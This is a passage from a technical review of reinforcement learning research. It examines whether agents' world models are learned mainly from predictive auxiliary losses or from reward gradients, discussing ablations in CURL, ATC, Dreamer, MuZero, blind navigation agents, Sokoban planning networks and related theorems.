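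A better reply, at least for world models, is that the objection applies much more to CURL than to losses that predict the future. In the table, the agent that predicts its next features and reward from the current image and action beat the agent with cropping alone in all five tasks. (Its scores are from a version that weights the two predictions equally; with the original weighting, it scored only 12 in the cheetah task.) When Li and colleagues ran the evolutionary search on the cheetah task, it also favoured this kind of loss, giving a weight of 0.63 to predicting the next features and reward and 0 to CURL's loss. The reward half of the prediction may account for part of this. SPR also supports this reply. With the same augmentations as DrQ, it scored higher in 23 of 26 Atari games, and without augmentation it did about as well as DrQ did with it.

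As with UNREAL, though, none of these scores shows what the networks trained with predictive losses contain.

### Prediction without planning in 2025 and 2026

More recently, researchers have examined whether explicit world models help mainly by improving the representation. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) introduced MR.Q, an agent that trains on a world model's prediction targets but never plans or simulates. Its encoder feeds an ordinary policy and two value networks. Small additional models use the features and an action to predict the next features, the reward and whether the episode ends. Gradients from these predictions update both the small models and the encoder.

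MR.Q used the same training settings across several common benchmarks and was competitive with specialised agents. It had fewer parameters and ran faster than general-purpose model-based agents.

Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single MR.Q agent on 200 tasks, including robot control, navigation and arcade games. They compared it with Newt, an agent that learns similar predictions and plans by searching through imagined sequences of actions. After 2 million steps, MR.Q's average score was 0.11 and Newt's was 0.08, but the two ended training at similar levels. They also took both agents after 10 million steps of training and fine-tuned them on 28 new tasks. Over 200,000 further steps, MR.Q's score rose from 0.13 to 0.62 and Newt's from 0.09 to 0.55.

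This is fairly good evidence that planning is unnecessary for this level of performance. It is much weaker evidence about prediction, because Newt trains on predictive losses too. To test the role of prediction, Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed MR.Q's encoder together with its predictive losses, and gave the policy and value networks the raw measurements of the robot's state and an encoded instruction. The full agent did better than this reduced agent in three of four groups of tasks and about equally well in the fourth. But the reduced agent still matched or beat Newt in all four.

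The comparison also can't separate the effect of the predictive losses from that of the encoder. Without either, the network's features varied far less. In one group of tasks, 21 independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation, compared with 89 in the full agent. More units in the value network also became inactive. So the extra losses may again have helped partly by keeping the network trainable. In a simpler experiment, Obando-Ceron and colleagues added the predictive representations to PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on two simulated robots. PPO alone gained little or nothing from larger networks, much like SAC and TD3 in Wang and colleagues' tests. With the predictive representations, it did better at every network size.

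MR.Q's predictive losses include reward prediction, so part of the gradient they send to the encoder comes from reward. The experiments also provide little evidence about sparse rewards. One of the benchmark's ten groups contains tasks originally designed for reaching goals, but the benchmark's designers gave them dense rewards. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say it remains unclear whether their findings extend to long-horizon environments, and that they don't yet fully understand why the predictive losses help.

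## Agents whose encoder or world model receives no reward gradient

CURL, SPR and MR.Q all train their encoders on gradients from both reward and an auxiliary loss, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributes to the representation. A more direct test is to block one of the two gradients with a stop-gradient, retrain the agent and measure how much worse it performs. Researchers have tried this with encoders and with explicit world models.

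### Encoders trained only on a contrastive loss

Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, trained encoders without any reward gradient, using a contrastive loss called Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC). ATC matches an observation with one from slightly later in the same episode (one step later in DMControl tasks, three in Atari games), whereas CURL matches two crops of the same observation. The network must pick the later observation out of a batch containing hundreds of others. The loss uses neither rewards nor actions. The policy and value estimates still learn from reward, but a stop-gradient keeps their gradients out of the encoder.

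On six DMControl tasks, agents whose encoders received no reward gradient performed about as well as or better than end-to-end agents, whose encoders learn from reward. On one of these tasks, which gives no reward until a pole is upright, the ATC agent learned considerably faster than the end-to-end agent. The end-to-end agents also trained on randomly shifted images, so augmentation can't explain this result as it explains much of CURL's.

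The clearest case for doing without reward gradients is a laser-tag game in DeepMind Lab, where the agent often sees its opponents but rarely tags one by acting at random. The agent trained end to end had an average score that stayed at zero, while the agent trained with ATC learned useful features from the opponents' appearance and began to score. In a maze where the goal is rarely in view, ATC at first did slightly worse than end-to-end training. It did better once Stooke and colleagues sampled its training examples in proportion to 1 + Σ γᵗ·|r(t)|, which favours observations that lead to reward. Reward then influenced which observations the encoder trained on, although reward gradients still didn't reach it.

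In Atari, ATC matched end-to-end training in five of eight games and did clearly worse in Breakout and Space Invaders. An analysis of Breakout suggests that an encoder trained with a contrastive loss can neglect the ball because the paddle's position is enough to tell most frames apart. A weak version of the encoder responded mostly to the paddle, while a stronger version and an end-to-end encoder both responded to the area near the ball. The stronger version had trained on batches that included neighbouring frames, which are harder to tell apart.

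Breakout also shows that when an encoder trained without reward gradients falls short, something other than the missing gradients can be the cause. In a separate experiment, Stooke and colleagues trained encoders on recordings of partly trained agents, then froze them and trained a new policy on top. Without any reward gradient, the frozen ATC encoder matched end-to-end training in Breakout. It had finished training before the new policy started, and it had seen more skilled play. Either could explain why the shortfall disappeared.

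In a similar experiment with CURL, Srinivas and colleagues stopped the value gradient before the convolutional layers but let it reach the layers just after them, so reward could still adjust how the agent combined its visual features. The agent learned nearly optimal behaviour in most of the DMControl tasks they tested. The main exception was the cheetah task, where the detached version did much worse.

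The cheetah's failure does not show that the task needs reward gradients, because ATC matched end-to-end training on it without them, though with twice as many encoder updates as usual. ATC may have succeeded because its loss compares different moments, which could make it better at capturing speed. A test of CURL suggests that motion matters here. When Srinivas and colleagues trained its contrastive loss on single frames instead of stacks, performance fell in tasks that require balance or coordination, such as the cheetah and the walker.

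These experiments test features more than world models, since neither loss uses actions. Stooke and colleagues found no strong improvement when they added actions to ATC. In DeepMind Lab, the agent's LSTM processes the encoder's output and learns from reward, so any knowledge of how the maze changes over time could have come from reward gradients.

### How Dreamer is built

Dreamer is better suited to the question because it has an explicit world model. It consists of that model, an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function), which all train while the agent plays. At each step, the world model does the following:

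1. A recurrent network combines its previous state, the previous features and the last action into a new state *h*.
2. A dynamics predictor uses *h* to predict the features *z* of the next observation before it arrives.
3. The encoder computes the actual *z* from *h* and the new observation *x*.
4. Other small networks use *h* and *z* to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward *r* and whether the episode continues, *c*.

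If the agent has just pulled the left lever in room 7, *h* must contain enough information to predict the features of a lit lamp. The third version of the agent, DreamerV3, minimises

L = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z) + max(1, D(sg(q) ‖ p)) + 0.1·max(1, D(q ‖ sg(p))),

where *q* is the encoder's distribution over *z*, *p* inside D is the dynamics predictor's distribution, and sg is a stop-gradient. The first D term moves the prediction towards the actual features. The other makes the features easier to predict, at a tenth of the weight, because features that are too easy to predict may contain little about the observation. Both terms switch off below 1, which also helps prevent this.

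The actor and critic learn from rollouts inside the model. Starting from a stored situation, the actor chooses about 15 actions in a row, the model predicts the resulting features and rewards, and the critic estimates the return after the last step. When Dreamer plays the real game, the actor chooses each action directly, without searching. In 200 million frames of an Atari game, DreamerV2 received about 50 million real inputs and trained its policy on 468 billion imagined states.

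Dreamer's scores are better evidence about its world model than UNREAL's scores are about its own, because Dreamer's policy practises only inside the model. If that policy does well in the real game, the model must be fairly accurate, at least for the situations the policy encounters.

In DreamerV2, gradients from the actor and critic don't change the world model. Reward affects the model's features mainly through the reward predictor, so a stop-gradient on the predictor's input removes most of reward's direct influence on them. The predictor can still learn to estimate reward from the features, and the actor needs those estimates for training. In DreamerV3, gradients from value prediction also shape the features, so a comparable test has to block both the reward and value gradients.

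### Cutting one signal at a time

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) tested DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games with either the image gradients or the reward gradients blocked. They counted a difference of less than 5% as a tie. Blocking the image gradients lowered the score in 51 games, raised it in 3 and left 1 tied. Blocking the reward gradients lowered it in 22, raised it in 15 and left 18 tied.

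Removing reward gradients lowered scores in 22 games and raised them in 15, a split that could easily arise by chance if these gradients made no difference on average. On a scale where 1 is a professional human player, the median score was 1.64 for the full agent, 1.68 without reward gradients and 0.04 without image gradients. The mean fell from 11.33 to 6.18 without reward gradients, but removing a normalisation layer lowered it about as much, and Hafner and colleagues point out that a few games with weak human scores dominate the mean. They suggest that features not trained to predict past rewards may generalise better to new situations, which could explain the 15 games that improved.

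This is the strongest evidence so far that a world model can do without reward gradients, but the makeup of the loss makes the result less surprising. DreamerV2 reconstructs 64 by 64 greyscale images, so its loss contains 4,096 squared pixel errors and a single squared reward error, all on the same scale. Reward probably had little effect on the features even in the full agent. Video Pinball, where DreamerV2 did unusually badly, may be an example. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the ball contributes too little to the reconstruction loss because it covers a single pixel. That agent was trained with reward gradients, which evidently didn't solve the problem.

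When the image gradients were removed, the D terms were still there, and constant features satisfy them perfectly. These terms therefore push the encoder to discard information, and only the reward and episode-end predictions oppose this. So the collapse doesn't show that reward can't train a world model. MuZero, which also has no reconstruction loss, plays Atari very well with a model trained on rewards, values and policies.

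In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks. They blocked either the reconstruction gradients or both the reward and value gradients, and concluded that the agent's performance rests "predominantly" on reconstruction. This extends the Atari result to a wider range of tasks and to a test that blocks value gradients as well as reward gradients.

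DreamerV3 is best known for collecting diamonds in Minecraft without human data, which no earlier algorithm had done. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the agent gets 1 point the first time in each episode that it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond, plus or minus 0.01 for each heart of health it regains or loses. The agent found a diamond in every training run, but by the end of training only 0.4% of episodes included one. This result can't separate the effect of prediction from that of reward, because the full agent trained on both signals and the early items give reward long before the diamond does. It is still sometimes cited as a triumph of prediction over sparse reward. The other agents tested, which had no world model, never found a diamond but obtained items as advanced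 as the iron pickaxe.

### When the model predicts features instead of images

Reconstruction forces Dreamer to represent nearly everything in the picture, so reward gradients might matter more in a model that can leave things out. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) tests a version of DreamerV3 that replaces the reconstruction loss with a self-predictive one. Before each observation arrives, the model uses *h* to predict the encoder's features of that observation. The loss compares the directions of the predicted and actual features, much as SPR's does. A stop-gradient blocks gradients through the target, and the predictor trains at a higher learning rate than the encoder, which should prevent collapse according to Tang and colleagues' theory.

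Hauri and Zenke used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with sparse rewards for achievements. Its score gives extra weight to rare achievements, so reaching a new one in 1% of episodes raises the score more than improving the success rate on an old one from 90% to 100%. Each agent played for a million steps.

| Agent on Crafter | Score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
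| Without reward gradients | 12.7% |
| Without the D terms | 6.3% |
| Without the new self-predictive loss | 3.2% |
| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 14.5% |

Blocking reward gradients lowered the score by about a fifth, while removing the self-predictive loss lowered it by about four fifths. The 3.5-point drop from blocking reward gradients is nearly twice the typical spread between runs, so those gradients probably help here. The agent trained without them still did almost as well as DreamerV3 with its reconstruction loss.

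A plausible guess about the difference from DreamerV2 is that reward gradients help most when the predictive loss, like a self-predictive loss, doesn't fix which features the representation encodes. Reward can then favour features that matter for achievements. The explanation remains uncertain because the comparison involves different games and different scores.

The Crafter score also slightly overstates how well Dreamer-CDP did. Dreamer-CDP's advantage over DreamerV3 could be due to chance, and its total reward was lower, at 9.8 compared with 11.7. Even so, the self-predictive loss replaced reconstruction quite well.

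MuDreamer, another version of Dreamer without reconstruction, trains its world model to predict values and the agent's actions. It scored only 7.3% in the same test, although Hauri and Zenke note that it had matched Dreamer on Atari and DMControl. They suspect actions are a weak signal in Crafter. MuDreamer's value targets would also be fairly uninformative early on, when the agent has unlocked few achievements.

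### World models trained before any task reward

Some researchers have trained the world model before giving the agent a task. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) is the best-known early example. The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* credits it with showing, in deep learning, that an agent can train entirely inside a learned model.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving in a car-racing game. They trained an autoencoder to compress each frame into 32 numbers, and then a recurrent network to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action. Neither network was trained on reward. They then trained a controller with 867 adjustable weights, using an evolutionary search that kept the versions with the highest total reward. The search couldn't change the world model, which had over four million weights.

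The controller averaged 906 points, just above the 900 at which the game counts as solved. A controller that received only the compressed frame, without the recurrent network's state, averaged 632. The recurrent network's predictive training therefore improved the agent's score considerably, even though it included no information about reward.

Their other game, based on Doom, is a less clear example of a world model trained without reward. The agent has to dodge fireballs, and its reward is the number of steps it survives. Here the controller trained wholly inside the model, so the model also had to learn to predict death, which is nearly the same as learning to predict reward.

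Random driving covers enough of a racetrack for a world model to learn the basics, but random play in Minecraft would rarely show it a mine. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with Plan2Explore, an agent that receives a bonus for novelty. Plan2Explore uses a world model like Dreamer's and adds several small networks that each predict the features of the next observation. The bonus is larger where these predictions disagree, because the model still has something to learn there. The agent practises reaching such situations in imagination, then visits them in the real environment. If an outcome is purely random, the networks should all come to predict the same average, and the bonus disappears.

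Plan2Explore uses task reward only after this exploration. The agent then learns to predict the reward from its stored experience and trains a policy inside the model, which it can do without acting in the environment again. On simulated robots, it performed nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had received the task reward from the start. The exploration bonus is technically a reward too, and it affects what the agent sees, but it is computed from the model's uncertainty and contains no information about the task.

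Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), starts from recorded video instead. Its training has three stages, and reward enters at the second:

1. The world model learns to predict video of people playing Minecraft, without any reward. Some of the video comes with a record of the players' actions.
2. Training continues on recorded play, with added outputs that predict the player's next action and the reward for a given task. Gradients from these outputs can change the pretrained network, alongside those from video prediction.
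3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined episodes, with rewards supplied by the reward model.

The summary of *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that the model gets most of its knowledge from video without action labels and needs only a small amount of labelled data to learn what actions do. If so, it learns most of what it knows about Minecraft before it receives any reward. According to the project page, the reward model can also recognise success in imagined situations. This is some evidence that the features learned from video prediction already contain what a reward predictor needs, although the reward gradients in the second stage could also have contributed.

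### Reward still steers the collection of data

In most of the experiments with blocked gradients, reward still influenced the world model through experience, because it trained the policy that collected the data. For example, DreamerV2's actor adds new episodes to the world model's data throughout training. As the actor gets better at a game, it reaches later levels, and the model learns about them.

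Removing reward's remaining influence on the encoder or world model requires training on data collected without using reward, such as data from random play, exploration for novelty or a fixed set of recordings.

| Experiment | Reward gradients in the encoder or model | What chose the actions in its training data |
|---|---|---|
| ATC trained during play | None | A policy trained on reward |
| ATC frozen after pre-training | None | Partly trained, reward-seeking agents |
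| Detached CURL | In the later layers only | A policy trained on reward |
| DreamerV2, DreamerV3 and Dreamer-CDP, reward gradients blocked | None from reward or value prediction | A policy trained on reward |
| Ha and Schmidhuber's car racing | None | Random choice |
| Plan2Explore before its task | None | A policy trained on novelty |
| Dreamer 4, first stage | None | Human players |

Only the last three meet this standard, and Dreamer 4 does so with a qualification. Its dataset is fixed, so the agent's own reward can't affect the model's training data, but the people recorded playing Minecraft had purposes of their own. They dig mines and build furnaces, so the recordings are full of situations that matter for obtaining diamonds. The frozen ATC encoders don't meet the standard, because reward-seeking agents produced their fixed dataset. Stooke and colleagues also trained ATC on 100,000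 steps of random Atari play, which does meet it. This helped in several games, including Space Invaders, but they used it only to initialise the encoder, which reward gradients then changed.

The confound can also exaggerate the importance of prediction. When Hafner and colleagues blocked DreamerV2's image gradients, the policy failed, so it probably seldom got past the opening stages of many games. The world model then had poorer data as well as poorer gradients, and the drop in 51 games reflects both. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of network depth by training different learners on data from the same explorer. A similar test for Dreamer would be to train its world model on one fixed dataset, with and without each gradient, and measure how well it predicts the results of actions, including actions that are rare in the data.

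Reward also has a little influence through the settings researchers choose. Stooke and colleagues chose the rate of encoder updates and the amount of image shifting partly based on the agents' scores. They found no strong link between ATC's accuracy at matching observations and later scores, so the contrastive loss alone would have been a poor guide to these settings.

### Gradients that are often dispensable

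In a few of these agents, reward contributes nothing to the world model except in the strictest sense. Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing model had no reward in its gradients or its data. Plan2Explore suggests that a world model can be learned without reward even where random behaviour would reach too little of the environment. In the rooms with locked doors, for example, an agent that seeks novelty has a reason to open each new door, so it could get to room 20 and learn what the lamps and shutters do along the way. A later section discusses where an agent's objective is located if its world model can be built before it is given a task.

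For agents that learn their task and their model together, the evidence supports the weak form much better. Most of what the encoder or world model learns usually comes from predictive gradients, and many agents perform measurably no worse without reward gradients. But the drop in performance ranges from none in DreamerV2's median score to about a fifth of Dreamer-CDP's score on Crafter and a large loss for detached CURL on the cheetah task. Sparse rewards don't reliably make reward gradients unnecessary, since removing them hurt performance on Crafter, where rewards are sparse, as well as on the cheetah task, where they are not. What the predictive loss leaves out seems to matter at least as much as how rare the rewards are. On the cheetah task, a different loss and more training made up for the missing reward gradients.

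## World models that form when reward is the only training signal

To test whether reward alone can produce a world model, researchers have to train an agent without any loss that reconstructs, predicts or matches observations, then examine the resulting network. Agents that perform well without reward gradients can't answer this question, because they show only that a world model doesn't need those gradients. Several agents trained on reward alone turned out to have a world model or a good part of one. They are the best evidence against crediting world models to auxiliary losses in general. How much they count against a claim about *sparse* rewards depends on how often each agent received reward and how long it trained.

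### An agent that sees one frame in ten

Brains make predictions even though evolution selected for survival and never for accurate prediction as such. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, tried to reproduce this in small agents with a method they call observational dropout. The agent consists of a policy and a second network, M, which outputs a made-up observation. Each step works as follows:

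1. With probability *p*, the policy receives the real observation.
2. Otherwise it receives M's output. M computes this from the agent's last action and the last observation the policy received, whether real or made up.
3. The environment carries on from its real state, and the reward depends only on that state.

No loss compares M's output with the observation it replaces. Training tries many slightly different sets of weights for the two networks and shifts the weights towards the sets that earned the most reward. If M's outputs come to resemble the missing observations, it must be because the resemblance helps the policy.

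In one task, the agent moves a cart back and forth to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. It could do this when it saw only 10% of the frames, and about half the time when it saw 5%. To test whether M had learned how the pole moves, Freeman and colleagues trained a new policy entirely inside M and then tried it on the original task. Some of the models trained with *p* at around 3% to 5% produced policies that swung the pole up and balanced it briefly. A few did better than a model of the same size trained explicitly to predict the next observation, but this advantage disappeared when the explicit model was ten times wider. When *p* was high, the policy didn't need M, and M never learned the dynamics.

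The models were also wrong in places where errors reduced reward only slightly. In one model, the pole came to rest at a tilt. Once the real pole is nearly upright, the policy can keep it there with occasional observations, so accurate predictions matter much less than they do during the swing. A simpler calculation in the paper also shows that a controller can work without an accurate model, since one designed for a random model of a balancing pole has a fair chance of balancing the real pole.

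In a grid world with apples and fires, a typical world model learned how the view shifts when the agent moves down or right, but not when it moves up or left. Moving in two directions was enough to collect apples. A loss for predicting the next view would have penalised errors equally in all four directions.

This M was a convolutional network, so it had to treat every square alike. A fully connected M with almost nine times as many parameters scored somewhat lower, and its outputs bore no recognisable relation to the next view. The policy had apparently learned to interpret them anyway. Training on reward with missing observations therefore didn't guarantee a predictive model, and whether one formed depended heavily on the network's structure. The car-racing experiment is weaker evidence that reward alone can produce a world model, because its inputs came from an autoencoder already trained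 on a reconstruction loss. The agent could still drive with 70% of the frames withheld.

None of these rewards was sparse. In the pole task, the reward depends on how close the cart is to the centre and the pole to vertical. In the grid world, which has 30 apples and 30 fires on 144 squares, the agent gains 1 point per step and 6 per apple, and loses 8 per fire. Training was also long, with about 61 million episodes for the pole agents (10,000 rounds, each testing 384 sets of weights for 16 episodes).

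### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to reach a given point in a 3D copy of a real house, without any auxiliary task such as prediction. The agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It has no camera or sense of touch, and receives only the coordinates of the goal, its own position and its heading. Its policy is an LSTM with no component designed to hold a map.

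The agent reached the goal in 95% of episodes in houses it had never visited. It scored 63 out of 100 on a scale that combines success with the directness of the path. A hand-written program that moves straight toward the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46, even with outside help on whether to turn left or right.

The agent uses its memory over long stretches. When Wijmans and colleagues erased everything except the current observation, the agent almost never succeeded, and its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. The memory also recorded collisions, though the agent has no collision sensor. A linear probe detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and ten of the 3,072 memory units were enough for 96%.

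To look for a map, they trained a separate network to predict the floor plan near the agent's path from the agent's final memory. They scored each prediction by dividing the area where the predicted and real plans overlapped by the total area they covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained LSTM led along the same path. This control was needed because even a random recurrent network retains traces of its inputs. The predicted plans often included a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed, but the separate network probably inferred some of these walls from what it had learned about corridors.

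A second agent, given a copy of the first agent's final memory and sent over the same route, took shortcuts and scored 85. An identical agent that started with an empty memory scored about 72, so the memory added about 13 points, rather than the 22 suggested by comparing the second agent with the first. The memory was equally useful on the way back. Because the second agent had been trained to use such memories, the experiment shows that the memory contains usable information, but not that the first agent uses it as a map.

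The contents of the agent's memory depend on the task. The agent's past positions were harder to decode if they were part of a detour that had looped back on itself, so the memory may have dropped information irrelevant to reaching the goal. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one, much like the lever agent with its 20-entry table. Surprisingly, Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of floor plans in the memory of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that a map forms only when the agent has no easier way to solve the task.

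The reward for any action other than stopping is

r = −(change in distance to the goal) − 0.001,

and stopping at the goal earns 2.5. One step along the best route therefore earns 0.249, and a bump into a wall costs 0.001. The distance here is the length of the shortest walkable path, which the simulator works out from the complete floor plan. If the agent walks straight towards a goal on the far side of a wall and the way round gets longer, it loses reward at once. So the reward was not only dense but itself full of information about the layout of the training houses. The agent then trained for about 2 billion steps.

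This is strong evidence that a map can form without a predictive loss. It provides almost no evidence about rare rewards, because an agent that received only the 2.5 reward for stopping in the right place would have had to find its first goals by chance.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make a level impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network of convolutional and LSTM layers to play Sokoban using ordinary reinforcement learning. The network repeats its computation several times before each action, but has no explicit world model, search procedure or auxiliary loss. It solved unfamiliar levels very well and did better when it had extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect from a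 planner.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of a network of this type. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did much better than similar probes on the raw picture of the level. As the network computed, the routes that the probes read out extended forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and other routes replaced those that ran into an obstacle.

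Bush and colleagues then added the probes' directions to the activations at chosen squares to encode a different route in the network. The agent often followed the new route even when it was longer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend this kind of intervention for showing that a network uses a representation. The intervention makes the Sokoban results stronger evidence of such use than the floor plans decoded from blind agents.

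The probes decode a plan, which isn't quite the same as a model of the environment. They show the moves the agent plans to make and the effects of those moves on boxes, but not how much the network represents about moves it would never make. Still, the network could hardly plan workable routes for unfamiliar levels without some information about which pushes are possible and where they lead.

Sokoban's reward is denser than the puzzle's description suggests. The agent loses 0.1 per step, gains 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off, and gains 10 for finishing. An agent early in training will sometimes push one of the four boxes onto a target. Bush and colleagues trained for 250 million steps, and Guez and colleagues for around a billion, on a set of 900,000 levels too large to memorise.

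### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero differs from these agents because it has an explicit world model. Its engineers built a network that takes features and an action and outputs the next features and a reward. Another network turns those features into a value estimate and a probability for each move. Only the training signal is unusual. The model runs forward for five steps along a sequence of recorded actions, and the loss is

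L = Σ [ℓ(reward) + ℓ(value) + ℓ(policy)], summed over k = 0 to 5,

where each ℓ measures the error in one kind of prediction after *k* steps. The value target is the outcome of the game, or the rewards over the next steps plus a later value estimate. The policy target comes from MuZero's own search, and is the share of the search that went to each move. Nothing in this loss compares the predicted features with what the agent saw next.

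Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) describe what such a model has to get right in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Take a set of policies and a set of functions *v* that assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent to the environment for these sets if, from every state and for every policy and function in them,

E(model)[r + γ·v(s′)] = E(environment)[r + γ·v(s′)].

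If the only function in the set is the optimal value function of the lever task, a model can leave out every lamp and still be value equivalent, because lamps don't affect that function. If the set also includes a function that is 1 when the lamp in room 7 is on and 0 otherwise, the model has to predict that lamp. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models are value equivalent, until only the environment's true dynamics remain. The model that reward produces is therefore only as complete as the range of policies and values it has to get right.

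In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) used a trained MuZero model to estimate the value of policies unlike those that had collected its training data. The estimates became less accurate as the policies became less familiar, which limited how far planning with the model could improve on MuZero's existing policy. The problem is less serious in actual play because the policy network steers the search towards moves for which the model is fairly accurate. One therefore can't infer from MuZero's scores that its model is a general-purpose simulator. Models trained on images also make errors about situations that were rare in their training data, so this weakness isn't unique to models trained on reward.

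MuZero learns Go with reward only at the end of each game, but self-play and search give it more to learn from. Self-play makes each result informative, as it does for AlphaZero, and search provides a policy target for every position, so the network gets far more targets than rewards. These targets contain no new observations of the board, but they train the network more thoroughly on the information from past results. This weakens what seems to be the best counterexample to the claim about sparse rewards. In Atari, where reward is often frequent, MuZero's largest experiment used 20 billion frames per game.

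Reward-based targets are no longer enough when the agent has little experience. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which plays each game for only about two hours, or 400,000 frames. Its main addition to MuZero is a self-predictive loss much like SPR's. EfficientZero's median score over 26 games was 1.09, where 1 is human performance. Removing the self-predictive loss lowered the median to 0.34 and the mean from 1.94 to 0.88. Removing either of the agent's two other improvements lowered the scores less.

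MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, 50,000 times as many as EfficientZero. The two results are consistent if reward-based targets can train a good model given enough experience and a predictive loss mainly reduces the amount of experience needed. But the ablation measured scores, and some of the benefit may again come from keeping the features varied.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) give some evidence about what these world models contain. They added reconstruction, contrastive or self-predictive losses to MuZero, which improved its scores on new levels of procedurally generated games. They also trained a separate decoder to turn MuZero's features back into images. In the decoded images, objects that matter for play were often missing or blurred when the agent had trained without an extra loss, and clearer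 when it had trained with reconstruction. The extra losses helped less consistently on robot tasks where the agent had to transfer to new goals instead of new levels.

### What a sufficiently general agent must contain

A different argument for reward starts from performance, with the theorem in *General agents contain world models*. It applies to environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent observes the full state, can get from any state to any other, and always faces the same transition probabilities. The agent receives a goal as input. A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and the agent's chance of achieving each one must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For any transition with true probability P, one can then compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

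|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true value. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the estimate is still within about 0.2. But with the same *n* and δ = 0.1, the permitted error for a transition with a probability of 0.001 is nearly five times that probability, so a very capable agent can encode almost no information about rare transitions.

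The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice. Suppose that the left lever in room 7 is faulty and lights the lamp only 70% of the time, and that the agent can return to the room as often as it likes. The agent must pull this lever ten times. If it starts by pulling the left lever in room 1, it succeeds if the lamp lights at most *k* times. If it starts with the right lever, it succeeds if the lamp lights more than *k* times. For *k* = 6, the second option succeeds with a probability of 0.65, so the best agent starts with the right lever. For *k* = 7, the first option succeeds with a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches to the left. An observer can use this switch at 7 out of 10 to estimate the lamp's probability as 0.7, without looking inside the network.

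Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem in three ways. One extension covers agents that choose at random between actions, provided that δ is below 1/2. If δ were 1/2 or more, an agent could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing even though it succeeded at least half as often as the best agent.

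A much smaller set of goals is also enough, with each choice being between one run of successes and one run of failures. In room 7, three lit lamps in a row (0.34) are more likely than a single failure (0.30), but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. If an agent chooses correctly both times, its choices narrow the probability of success to between 0.68 and 0.72.

The third extension covers environments that the agent can't fully observe. As Cifuentes explains, this result is weaker than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states and there is no time limit. The agent can use all its knowledge in its first choice, then move at random until it has pulled the lever often enough by accident. It may achieve a goal without any way of knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know anything about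 the transitions. A penalty for taking longer might also make the result false.

These theorems support the case for reward only conditionally. If training on reward alone produces an agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks, it has also produced a world model without a predictive loss. Neither the theorems nor the paper's experiments show that a sparse reward can produce such an agent. The test agents acted in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and each planned with an explicit model fitted to between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.17 to 0.03 with more data and longer goals, so the method works, but the knowledge it recovered came from observed transitions, not from reward.

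The theorems also do not apply to an agent with one narrow goal, such as the original lever agent. *General agents contain world models* proves that if an agent only has to reach the right state on its next step, even an optimal policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

### When reward was enough

The agents that developed a world model from reward had several things in common.

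| Agent | Reward | Experience | Why a model or memory helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole agents of Freeman and colleagues | Informative at nearly every step | About 61 million episodes | Most observations are missing |
| Blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues | Every step, based on the shortest path | About 2 billion steps | The agent can't see, and each house is new |
| Sokoban networks | Every step, with points for single boxes | 250 million to about 1 billion steps | Mistakes are permanent, and each level is new |
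| MuZero at Go | One result per game, plus search targets for every position | Very many games of self-play | The search runs on the model |

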